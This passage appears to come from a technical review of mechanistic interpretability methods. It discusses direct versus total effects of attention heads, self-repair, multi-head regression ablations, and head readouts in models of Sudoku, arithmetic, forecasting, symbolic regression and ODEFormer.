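Measuring the direct effect of changing a head means holding every later component at its original value. An ordinary ablation lets those components respond, so it measures the total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes these definitions from causal inference but reverses the signs.

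In the example, the MLP comes after head A and contributes −1.0 to the logit difference. Suppose it writes only in response to head A, so it writes nothing when the analyst sets head A's output to zero. The embedding contributes +0.2 and head B contributes −1.0 with or without this change.

| | Head A | MLP | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +1.5 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Head A removed, MLP held fixed | 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
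| Head A removed, MLP responds | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

The direct effect is −0.3 + 1.8 = 1.5, which is also what direct logit attribution gives before scaling. The total effect is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5. After the final normalisation, with its scale recomputed each time, the direct effect is 0.875 and the total effect is 0.353.

Both figures are correct. Head A adds 1.5 towards "−", and removing it would shift the model's preference by only 0.5. Treating the ablation result as a measure of what the head writes would therefore underestimate its contribution by two thirds, while using the attribution to predict the ablation result would overestimate the change threefold. The summed attributions of several heads can also differ from the effect of ablating them together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds up the attributions of a set of heads, but does not assume that the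 sum equals the effect of intervening on them.

### Self-repair

In the example, removing head A directly lowers the logit by 1.5, and the MLP's response raises it by 1.0. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.0.

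Wang and colleagues had seen backup heads take over when they removed the name movers in GPT-2 Small. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer, not a single head, with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

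Wang's group suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads while running models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and very uneven. A model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on another. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after they removed a head that supported it.

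Part of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, which reduces the normalisation scale and enlarges the remaining contributions. If those contributions also raise the logit of the token the head promoted, that logit partly recovers. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and every case with zero ablation. They therefore suggest either freezing the normalisation scale or avoiding zero ablation.

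Individual MLP neurons accounted for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts. Many had been opposing the head, as the MLP does in the example, and opposed it less once it was removed.

#### An opposition that was already there

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In their account, later components already counteract a component in proportion to what it writes, so ablating that component also removes the counteraction. The later components don't detect the loss and compensate for it.

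To test this, they asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values between their activation on a statement and their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They expressed each value as a dose $\lambda$, from +1 for the original activation to −1 for the opposite one, and measured how much each later direction $r$ contributed to the answer:

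$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

A direction with negative $\gamma_r$ opposes the neuron. A component that switched on only after a loss would instead give a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the Mary and John task followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

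This also helps explain why ablations disagree. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, the midpoint of 3 is a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −1.5, which is beyond the false statement's dose of −1. If the two activations are 3.5 and 2.5, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −6. Zero ablation can therefore be a mild intervention on one pair of statements and an extreme one on another.

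The evidence is good for the task Ahmad and colleagues studied, but they tested language models on a single true-or-false question and chose directions whose top or bottom tokens concern truth or falsity. They also acknowledge that many smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that backup heads may respond mostly indirectly to the removal of other heads. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing, as expected if they were already opposing the retrieval heads. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads, the suppressing heads still responded, but the backup heads hardly did. The backup heads must be responding through other components, or to some other consequence of the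 removal.

A small total effect doesn't show that a readout was wrong, because later components may have made up for what the head wrote.

### Heads that matter without a direct contribution

The opposite mismatch occurs when direct logit attribution assigns no contribution to a head, but removing the head changes the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* examines both mismatches in five language models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The models calculated determinants and integrated by parts, and the researchers collected solutions whose only arithmetic error was a wrong sign. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's logit.

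Two heads in layer 60 of Gemma-3-27B contributed essentially nothing directly to the lead. Yet on 73 held-out integrals, zeroing one lowered the lead by 0.45, and zeroing the other raised it by 0.51. These two heads must have acted through later MLPs, an effect that direct logit attribution assigns to the MLPs alone. Neither change reversed a sign. Zeroing all the heads identified as pushing towards the written sign lowered the lead by 0.80 and reversed the sign in 5 of the 73 cases.

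Phi-4 showed the reverse. Head 33 in layer 36 had a direct contribution of 2.89 on determinants, larger than any MLP layer's. Zeroing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

In most of the models, the sign depended mainly on late MLPs. In Qwen-2.5-72B, removing the head with the strongest direct push towards the wrong sign on determinants lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.17. Removing the sign direction from a set of late MLP layers lowered it by 2.52. This comparison favours the MLPs because it sets one head against several layers, but zeroing every head in that head's layer also failed to reverse any of the 147 signs.

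Finding the right components did not guarantee control over the sign either. The researchers subtracted a direction that represents "minus" at the late layers they had identified. Depending on the model and task, this reversed between 4% and 93% of wrongly written minus signs in held-out solutions. Phi-4 had the most sharply localised decision and was the hardest to change. On determinants, its preferred sign typically led by 17.8 logits, so even a large shift in the logits could leave the answer unchanged.

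### Estimating many heads by regression

When several heads can do the same job, removing them one at a time may make each one look unimportant. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, when they asked models to name the main object in an image. They blocked the flow of image information through a head by replacing the image's keys and values with averages from 100 other images. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

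They therefore blocked many heads at once:

1. Choose 75% of the model's heads at random, block them, and record the logit of the correct answer.
2. Repeat this 10,000 times for the same image.
3. Rescale the logits so that 0 means every head is blocked and 1 means every head is intact.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which heads are intact.

The linear model is

$$\hat\pi(x)=b+\sum_h \theta_h x_h,$$

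where $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The coefficient $\theta_h$ estimates the head's contribution.

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose two heads can each supply the object's name, and the logit is 1 if at least one is intact and 0 otherwise. Blocking either head alone doesn't change the logit. But if the analyst blocks each head with probability 75%, the logit is always 1 when the first head is intact and averages 0.25 when it is blocked. The regression therefore gives each head a coefficient of 0.75. With a blocking probability of 12.5%, the coefficient would be only 0.125, because the other head would usually be intact and keep the logit at 1.

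In each of the ten models tested, the fitted model explained more than 77% of the variance in the logit on average. Kim and colleagues then blocked all the heads and restored them in order of their coefficients. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this recovered 80% of the logit with fewer heads than ranking them by attention weights or by single ablations. Destroying most of the logit took many more heads than recovering it, which suggests that the model has many redundant heads. The coefficients did not correlate significantly with how much each head attended to the image.

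The coefficients describe the model with most of its heads blocked, so adding them up may not give the intact model's output. In the two-head case, the regression predicts a logit of about 1.56 when both heads are intact, but the true value is 1. The method is also slow, taking about 0.81 GPU-hours per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It suits cases where ablating one head at a time has little effect and the analyst suspects redundancy.

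### A checklist for testing a readout

1. Compare the chosen heads with random heads. The random sets should be the same size and contain none of the chosen heads, and it is best to draw several, preferably from the same layers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses five draws for each set size. In the sign-error study, removing the sign direction from the chosen MLP layers of Phi-4 lowered the lead on held-out determinants by 0.19, while doing the same in random sets of layers lowered it by 2.70. Random heads were also the control that counted against the OmniLens toxicity ranking in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

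2. Choose heads on one set of inputs and test them on another. Zeroing the chosen heads in Gemma lowered the lead by 1.64 on the integrals used to choose them, but by only 0.80 on new ones. Gema and colleagues tested the LOCOS heads on 800 held-out trials for the same reason.

3. Test an unrelated task. If the model also gets worse at that, the intervention may have damaged it generally. Correct answers to the original task are useful too. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the "minus" direction fixed many wrong minus signs in determinants, but it also broke 131 of 138 correct ones and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents "minus", and not the mistake.

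4. Remove heads as a group as well as one at a time. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose joint removal produces a chosen impairment. In the 50 sets with two or more heads, no head produced the impairment alone. Single ablations can still be informative in small models. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) made attention uniform in small transformers, and changing one head at a time gave the same trend as changing all of them, but usually a weaker one.

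## Head readouts in models of symbolic and numerical tasks

Head readouts are easier to check in models that solve puzzles, do arithmetic or infer formulas, because an analyst can compute the right answer and often the intermediate results too. For example, an analyst can test directly whether a head lowers the logits of illegal Sudoku moves, whereas deciding whether a list of promoted words has a theme takes judgement. But these models break some assumptions behind the standard readouts. A token may be a single digit of a longer number, the output may be a real number with no tokens, and in an encoder–decoder model many heads have no direct path to the output.

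### Reading a small vocabulary

A symbolic-regression model, which finds a formula that fits given data, may have an output vocabulary of only about 20 tokens, so an analyst can read a head's contribution to every token instead of only the top ten. The analyst can also use the average contribution over the whole vocabulary as the baseline, without having to pick a second token for comparison.

Grouping the tokens by their role in a formula helps in interpreting a head's output. Suppose a head adds 2.2 to the logit of `sin`, 2.0 to `cos`, 1.8 to `+`, and nothing to the variables `x` and `y`. The average over the three operators is 2.0, so the head mainly promotes operators of any kind, and it raises `sin` only 0.2 above that average. An analyst who compared only `sin` with `x` would find a difference of 2.2 and might label this a sine head.

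A small vocabulary also raises the score expected from guessing. Three tokens chosen at random from 20 include the right one 15% of the time, compared with 0.006% for GPT-2's vocabulary.

### Sudoku heads that suppress illegal digits

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, by Kniazev and Fijalkow, studies a Sudoku model with 8 layers of 8 heads that solves 97.5% of held-out puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each cell, and a few special tokens. The rules of Sudoku determine which placements are illegal, so the researchers could label every board automatically.

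They projected head outputs onto the placement tokens at the position where the clues end. One head attends to a group of three columns. If a column already contains a digit, the head lowers that digit's logit throughout the column and slightly raises it in the other two. If the column doesn't contain the digit, the head raises that digit's logit throughout the column. Other heads do the same for rows and boxes.

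Mean ablation gave results consistent with the projections. When the researchers replaced the output of head 6 in layer 4 with its average, the logits of illegal placements in columns 4–6 rose by 1.43, while those in other columns fell by 0.17. For head 8 in layer 5, which specialises in rows 7–9, the corresponding changes were +1.69 and −0.22. The head that specialises in a single box showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

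The agreement is convincing because the projections predicted the sign of the change and where on the board it would occur. They did not predict its size, since the effect of ablation also includes the responses of later layers. The researchers ablated only three of the model's 64 heads and did not work out how the heads select the positions they attend to.

#### A contribution that some comparisons hide

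The same model has 91 neurons in its last MLP that each respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Such a neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell almost equally, so it contributes almost nothing to the logit difference between the right digit and another digit in the same cell. Comparing the right digit with a placement in another cell would reveal the neuron's effect, which is to make the model fill its own cell next. Earlier layers have already ranked the right digit first within the cell in 98.77% of cases.

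Ablation confirmed this on boards with two such cells. Disabling the neurons for one cell lowered the logit of its correct digit by 11.4 and raised the logit of the other cell's digit by 0.66. Projection had given a boost of only 3.00 per neuron, probably because Kniazev and Fijalkow projected the neuron's output weights without multiplying them by its activation. The 3.00 would then be the boost per unit of activation.

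#### Choosing what to probe for

Computable labels also make it easy to try several kinds of probe. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit was present in each row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. The model evidently represents the board in terms of the units that the rules refer to. When the researchers changed these directions to indicate that the right digit was already present, the model's top prediction changed in about 99% of cases in most layers.

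The accuracy of these probes fell towards zero when the researchers reused them later in a puzzle. The probes' scores still separated present digits from absent ones almost perfectly, so the model had kept the information. But the probes' thresholds came from the sparse boards at the start of a puzzle and did not suit nearly full ones.

### Numbers made of several tokens

When a model writes a number one digit at a time, a head's contribution to the token "7" has a different meaning at each position, and it may say little about the size of the number. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a model with two layers of four heads that multiplies four-digit numbers and writes the answer from the last digit to the first. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two factors, counted from the right starting at zero, the value behind digit $k$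 of the answer is

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor \hat c_k/10\right\rfloor .$$

The model outputs $c_k$, and $r_k$ is the carry. For 12 × 34, the last digit is 2 × 4 = 8, with no carry. The value for the tens digit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model should write "0" and carry 1. The output token would also be "0" if the value were 0 or 20, but the carry would be different, which would change the next digit.

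Bai and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict $\hat c_k$ from the residual stream before the last MLP. The probes were much more accurate on this model than on one trained in the ordinary way, which almost always got the answer wrong. The successful model had trained on written intermediate steps that the researchers gradually removed.

They also replaced single digits in the input and measured how the logits of each output digit changed. They call this "logit attribution", but it measures the effect of an input digit through the whole model and doesn't project any head's output.

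To see what individual heads write, they examined the geometry of the head outputs. A first-layer head typically attends to one digit from each factor. If it gives them weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, its output is approximately

$$\alpha\,W_OW_V e_{a_i}+(1-\alpha)\,W_OW_V e_{b_j},$$

where $e$ is a digit's embedding. When the weights are unequal, the outputs for all pairs of digits form clusters, one for each value of the more strongly weighted digit. Within every cluster, the points for the other digit form a smaller copy of the same overall shape. The output therefore identifies both digits, but it is a weighted sum of two vectors and doesn't yet contain their product as a number. With equal weights, the pairs (3, 7) and (7, 3) would produce the same vector, which would do no harm because their products are equal.

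### Why projection misses a head that an addition needs

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a transformer with two layers of one head each to add numbers modulo 59, some of them given as variables. For instance, after "c=1, b=17, a=42", the model has to output 36 for "b+19". The model has no normalisation or biases, so each component's direct contribution to the logits needs no correction.

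The first layer's head copies each variable's name to the number assigned to it, and the operands of the sum to the final position. The second layer's head uses the names to find the right numbers and brings them to the final position. The residual stream there points in almost the same direction as $z_a+z_b$, the sum of that head's OV outputs for the two numbers. An MLP then adds the two numbers.

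To test this account, Exoo and colleagues computed

$$W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}(z_a+z_b)$$

for every pair of numbers, leaving out the rest of the model. The result was right for 99.94% of the pairs, or all but about two of the 3,481. Few readouts of language models allow such an exhaustive test.

Direct logit attribution would miss the second head's role almost entirely. If the head's attention weights don't depend on the two numbers, its direct contribution to the logit of answer $c$ has the form

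$$D_c(a,b)=f_c(a)+g_c(b).$$

Compare the right answer, $a+b$, with the number one higher. For a fixed $a$, as $b$ runs through all 59 values, $a+b$ and $a+b+1$ each run through every possible answer once. The $f$ terms for the two answers therefore have the same total. The same holds for the $g$ terms with $b$ fixed, so

$$\sum_{a,b}\big[D_{a+b}(a,b)-D_{a+b+1}(a,b)\big]=0 .$$

On average, the head directly contributes exactly as much to the next number as to the right answer, and the same is true for an answer that is off by any other fixed amount. However, the model could not add the numbers without this head.

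This also explains why Exoo and colleagues' probes could predict the model's answer after the MLP but not before it. A linear probe on $z_a+z_b$ computes scores of the same form as $D_c$, so it can't learn addition modulo 59 however much data it has. The vector still identifies both numbers, so the probe's failure doesn't mean that information is missing. Probes for the individual operands would be a better test of what the head contributes.

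Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, found a similar division of labour in a model that solves networks of equations modulo 23. Each token's embedding has separate parts for syntax, variable name, operation and value. The researchers measured how much the OV matrices of each group of heads lengthen each part. The first-layer heads that read the variables in an equation mainly pass on their names, and second-layer heads use the names to retrieve values for the MLP to add. This readout identifies the kind of information a head moves without projecting anything onto output tokens, but it has no sign because it measures length.

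### Models that output real numbers

Some models of physical systems and time series predict a measurement directly. In place of an unembedding matrix they have a linear output layer, which converts the final vector to the predicted quantity. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied a minimal case with one layer and one head. If $e_t$ is the embedding of the latest measurement and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output layer, the prediction is

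$$\hat y_{t+1}=W_{\text{out}}\,e_t+\sum_j A_{tj}\,W_{\text{out}}\,v_j .$$

Each term is in the units of the prediction. For example, if a model predicts a temperature of 21.5 °C, the latest measurement's embedding might contribute 15.0 degrees, and the head might contribute 8.0 degrees from one earlier measurement and −1.5 from another. The prediction doesn't pass through a softmax, so the analyst doesn't need a second output for comparison.

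The zero point of the scale still matters. If the same model predicted in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius, its components and biases would have to supply another 273.15, and whichever supplied it would look very important. Subtracting each component's average contribution over a dataset removes this constant. Many forecasting models also rescale each series before processing it, and the analyst then has to multiply the contributions by the same factor to recover the original units.

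The readout is simpler still for in-context linear regression. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses a single attention layer that takes example input-output pairs and predicts the output for a new input. The prediction is one entry of the layer's final matrix, and there is no layer normalisation, so a head's direct contribution is the number it adds to that entry.

#### What a negative contribution can mean

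In a language model, a head with a negative contribution lowers a token's logit. In a numerical model, it may just supply a term that the correct formula subtracts. Evenly spaced measurements of a simple oscillation, for example, follow

$$x_{t+1}=2\cos(\omega)\,x_t-x_{t-1},$$

where $\omega$ is the angle the oscillation advances between measurements. The measurement before last has a coefficient of −1.

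One head alone has trouble producing this formula. If the model embeds each measurement by multiplying it by a fixed vector, without position information, the head's contribution from measurement $x_j$ is $A_{tj}\,k\,x_j$, where $k$ is the same for every position. Attention weights are never negative, so all the coefficients have the same sign. Duthé and colleagues found that a model consisting of one such head smooths the series too much when the true formula needs coefficients of both signs. A second head or the direct path from the latest measurement's embedding could supply the missing sign.

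#### Where the linear readout stops working

For nonlinear systems, Duthé and colleagues replaced the linear output layer with an MLP. The head's output then affects the prediction only through a nonlinear function, so the prediction no longer splits into exact contributions. An analyst can still measure how the prediction changes when the head's output changes.

Other forecasting models do have a vocabulary. Chronos, for example, rescales measurements and rounds them to a fixed set of values, each of which is a token. A head in its decoder contributes to the logits of these tokens, and since each token covers a numerical range and the ranges are ordered, an analyst can plot the contributions as a curve. A head might raise the logits of all high values, or widen the forecast by raising the logits at both extremes.

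Forecasting models can also contain information that their output layers don't use. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) tests models on series that depend on other series. A trained linear readout recovered values of the other series from the internal representation of Chronos-2, a later model. Forecasts based on these values were better than the model's own. The readout received training that the model's output layer did not, so the comparison shows what information was available, but not how the model makes its forecasts.

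### Encoder heads have no direct contribution

Direct logit attribution is undefined for an encoder head, because the head's output reaches the logits only through the decoder's cross-attention. The logic model in *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) has an encoder of width 128 and a decoder of width 64, so its unembedding matrix can't even multiply an encoder vector. If the widths match, the multiplication gives a list of tokens, but the list doesn't correspond to anything the model computes.

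An analyst can follow one route from an encoder head to the output by including a cross-attention head's OV circuit. Let $\tilde b_j$ be the encoder head's output at input position $j$, after the encoder's final normalisation with its scale frozen. Its contribution to the logit of token $t$ through one cross-attention head is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,w_t\cdot W_OW_V\,\tilde b_j ,$$

before the decoder's own final normalisation. There is one such number for each cross-attention head, or 256 for ODEFormer. Adding them up still leaves out the encoder head's effects on later encoder layers, on where cross-attention reads, and on later decoder layers. The sum is a contribution through a chosen set of routes, and it could be small for an encoder head that matters a great deal.

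Cross-attention is easier to trace to input positions than to individual encoder heads. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) splits the output of a decoder's cross-attention block into one vector per encoder position, plus the residual stream entering the block. But each encoder vector combines the outputs of many encoder heads, so the split doesn't show which heads supplied the information.

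#### Using the decoder as a lens

Langedijk and colleagues' solution, the DecoderLens, skips the remaining encoder layers and gives the decoder an intermediate encoder layer to read instead:

$$\operatorname{DecoderLens}(w,i)=\operatorname{Dec}\big(f(\operatorname{Enc}(w)_i)\big).$$

Here $w$ is the input, $i$ is the encoder layer, and $f$ is the encoder's final normalisation. The decoder generates a complete output, which is easier to interpret than a list of tokens.

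One study applied the method to a six-layer model that finds truth values satisfying a logical formula. For the formula "either not $d$ or not $a$, but not both", the output from layer 3 incorrectly made both variables false. This would make sense if the model had processed each negation but had not yet combined the two. From layer 4 onwards, the output correctly made $a$ false and $d$ true.

On average, 29% of the 242 correctly formatted answers satisfy a given formula, which gives this task an exact baseline. Outputs from the embeddings and the first two layers were nearly all correctly formatted but scored below this baseline, so they showed no sign of a solution. The decoder produced the right format even when Langedijk and colleagues gave it random noise. A well-formed output from an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the encoder has computed anything.

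Speech-recognition models have the same structure. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the speech model Whisper under the name Encoder Lens. They found that the decoder struggled to produce coherent text without the final normalisation. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) also uses the DecoderLens on Whisper. The method decodes a whole layer, so it can't isolate a single encoder head. To study individual heads, Glazer and colleagues replaced or removed a head's output and let the rest of the model run.

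Interventions can also measure how much an encoder component matters to the task. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 710-million-parameter Chronos model and removed 392 of their features one at a time. Every removal increased the forecast error, measured by a standard score for probabilistic forecasts. The largest increase came from removing a feature in the middle of the encoder, where the important features detect abrupt changes. The final encoder layer had the richest set of recognisable concepts, but removing progressively more of its features improved the forecasts. The features that are easiest to describe may therefore not be the ones the forecasts depend on most.

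### Circuits in a symbolic-regression model

NeSymReS is an encoder–decoder model that reads a set of data points and writes a formula with a placeholder for each numerical constant. A separate optimiser fits the constants afterwards, so the model's logits contain no information about their values. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) looked for the encoder components the model needs to write particular operators, such as `sin` or `+`. They call such a set of components a circuit, a broader use of the word than in "OV circuit".

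For each operator, they collected 500 formulas that the model reconstructs correctly. The formulas for `sin` excluded `cos`, so the two could not be confused. They used 100 of each operator's formulas to find circuits and the other 400 to test the circuits.

#### How PATCHES searches

Their search method, PATCHES, evaluates whole sets of components together. It gives each component a number between 0 and 1, and excludes those with a number above 0.5. It then replaces the activations of the excluded components and measures how well the model still predicts the operator. An evolutionary algorithm generates 40 candidate sets, shifts its search towards the best of them, and repeats this for 250 generations. The quantity it minimises is

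$$F(C)=|C|+100\sum_i\max\big(0,\;T_i-S_i(C)\big),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of components in the circuit, $S_i$ is a performance score and $T_i$ is the score required. A circuit that performs well enough pays no penalty, so the search then favours smaller ones.

A correct circuit had to meet three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** with everything outside the circuit replaced, performance stays within 10 percentage points of the full model's.
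- **Completeness:** with the circuit itself replaced, performance falls below 25%.
- **Minimality:** replacing any one component of the circuit makes it fail.

One circuit for `sin` has 57 components. `sin` was always among the model's top three tokens when only these components were left intact, and never when only these were replaced.

#### What the search found

Of the 28 circuits that van Breda and Acar found, 13 met all three criteria. Many of the others failed because of the replacement values. When they replaced every component with its average over versions of the formula with other operators, `+` was still among the top three tokens 99% of the time. The model writes `+` so often that it remains a good guess without any information from the data, so no circuit for `+` could pass the completeness test with these averages. Averages over 1,000 training formulas worked better for operators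 such as `sin`.

A circuit can meet the criteria and still behave differently from the full model. One circuit for `log` ranked it first in 66% of cases, compared with 31% for the full model. The circuit still passed because `log` was always among the top three tokens for both. Some of the excluded components evidently make `log` less likely to rank first.

The circuits contained between 40% and 78% of the model's components. Van Breda and Acar attribute this to the vocabulary of about 20 tokens, which they think forces each component to serve several purposes. But they also mention that circuits for continuing sequences are similarly large in language models, which have large vocabularies. Another possible reason is that the encoder runs only once, so its output has to support every token of the formula.

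They then trained probes on ten components inside each circuit and ten outside it. Accuracy was high in both groups. It was generally somewhat higher inside the circuit, but the difference was significant only for `log`. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't identify the components that a circuit needs. The full model may still use the information outside the circuit, because a minimal circuit leaves out any component whose function another component can perform.

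#### A different meaning of direct logit attribution

Van Breda and Acar also report that "direct logit attribution" fails to find good circuits. They use the term for replacing one component at a time, letting the effect propagate through the rest of the model, and recording the change in the logit. This measures a total effect and involves no projection, which wouldn't be available in the encoder anyway.

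They ranked the components by the size of this change, replaced all of them, and then restored them in that order. Restoring the first 50 components did not improve performance, and the model met the faithfulness criterion only after they had restored almost all the components.

If an operator needs 57 components at once, even a perfect ranking could show no improvement until most of them were restored, so the flat start is weaker evidence against the ranking than it seems. The stronger evidence is that restoring components in ranked order took nearly the whole encoder, although PATCHES had found circuits about half that size. The components' individual effects were a poor guide to which components are sufficient together.

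Van Breda and Acar conclude that both this method and probing capture mainly correlations. That fairly describes probing, but replacing a component is a causal test. Its weakness here is that the effects of individual replacements aren't additive. Their result is evidence against building circuits from single ablations, but it has no bearing on projecting head outputs, which worked well in the Sudoku model. An analyst could project the outputs of the decoder heads in NeSymReS, but van Breda and Acar did not search the decoder.

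## A worked case: how ODEFormer infers a differential equation

An ordinary differential equation describes how fast a quantity changes. The logistic equation, for example, describes growth that slows as it approaches a limit:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=A\,x\,(B-x),\qquad x(t)=\frac{B}{1+e^{-AB(t-t_0)}} .$$

A population that follows this equation grows almost exponentially while it is small and levels off near $B$. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that is steepest at time $t_0$, when the population is $B/2$ and its growth rate is $AB^2/4$. The equation is autonomous, meaning $t$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the slope depends only on the current value of $x$.

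ODEFormer takes measurements of such a curve as input and outputs the equation. The usual method is to estimate the slope from neighbouring measurements, then search for a formula that gives the slope from the value. ODEFormer never receives slopes, so one question is whether it has learned to estimate them.

### From measurements to a formula

The model has 86 million parameters. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that it has 16 decoder layers, but the interpretability project discussed below lists only 12, numbered 4–15 after encoder layers 0–3. Anyone repeating the work should first count the layers in the released weights.

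Training used 50 million random equations and their numerical solutions. The equations combine addition and multiplication with sines, reciprocals and squares. Before the model reads a trajectory, the software rescales the times to run from 1 to 10 and divides each variable by its initial value, so every variable starts at 1.

Each number becomes three tokens, for its sign, its first four digits and its exponent. For instance, 2.4242 becomes `+`, `2424` and `E-3`. The encoder then merges the tokens of each time point into a single vector, so an encoder attention map has one row and one column per time point. The decoder writes each operator before its arguments, so it needs no brackets. For example, it writes $\cos(2.4242x)$ as `cos`, `mul`, `+`, `2424`, `E-3`, `x`.

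ODEFormer generates formulas by beam sampling, which extends several partial formulas in parallel and adds some randomness at each step. By default it produces 50 candidates. The software solves each candidate equation numerically and keeps the one whose solution best fits the measurements, as measured by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect fit scores 1, and predicting the average everywhere scores 0.

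### The derivative hypothesis

A team led by Valentin Slepukhin studied ODEFormer at the tenth AI Safety Camp, a programme that hosts team research projects, and published its intermediate results as *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations*. The camp ran from January to April 2025, according to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*. The team chose ODEFormer because the mathematics of its task is well understood, so the only open question is how the network carries it out.

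The researchers hypothesised that the encoder would estimate the derivative $dx/dt$ at the measured points. The decoder would then try out functions $f(x)$, compare them with the derivative, and stop when the match was good enough. The alternative was that ODEFormer recognises equations from a mixture of overall patterns, such as periodicity or the value a curve approaches.

The second part doesn't fit well with the published procedure. The software calculates $R^2$ outside the network, after the decoder has finished, by comparing whole trajectories rather than slopes, so the network doesn't have to calculate the fit itself. d'Ascoli and colleagues also found that increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 50 improved the fit to the given trajectory but hardly improved predictions from a new starting value, so ODEFormer can evidently write a useful equation without comparing finished candidates.

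The first part is more plausible. A review of equation-discovery methods, *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026), says that ODEFormer avoids computing derivatives directly during training. This doesn't establish what the trained network computes internally.

### Where the encoder heads attend

The team's "attention lens" plots show only where heads attend. On logistic curves, head 7 in encoder layer 2 attended mostly to the steep part of the curve. The attended region moved when the team changed the curve's position and steepness. Head 8 in layer 0 produced a pattern that resembled the curve, but less closely when the curve rose than when it fell.

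Head 7 is late enough in the encoder to detect slope. At the start, each encoder position contains only one time and the values measured at that time, so a layer-0 head can't pick out positions by their slope. By layer 2, earlier heads could have copied neighbouring measurements into each position.

But the head could produce the same map without computing any slopes. In a one-dimensional autonomous equation, the value of $x$ determines the slope, and a logistic curve is steep where $x$ is far from both 0 and $B$. A head that selects intermediate values would attend to the same points, so testing more logistic curves can't separate the two explanations. Even if the head does select points for their steepness, it might pass on the slope, the time or the measured value.

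The team also found heads in layer 0 that attend to the maximum and minimum of a trajectory. In one dimension, the solution of an autonomous equation either always rises or always falls, so its maximum and minimum are its first and last points. (The ODEFormer paper adds that such solutions can't have inflections, but the logistic curve has one.) On these curves, a head that attends to the earliest and latest times would look the same as one that finds extremes.

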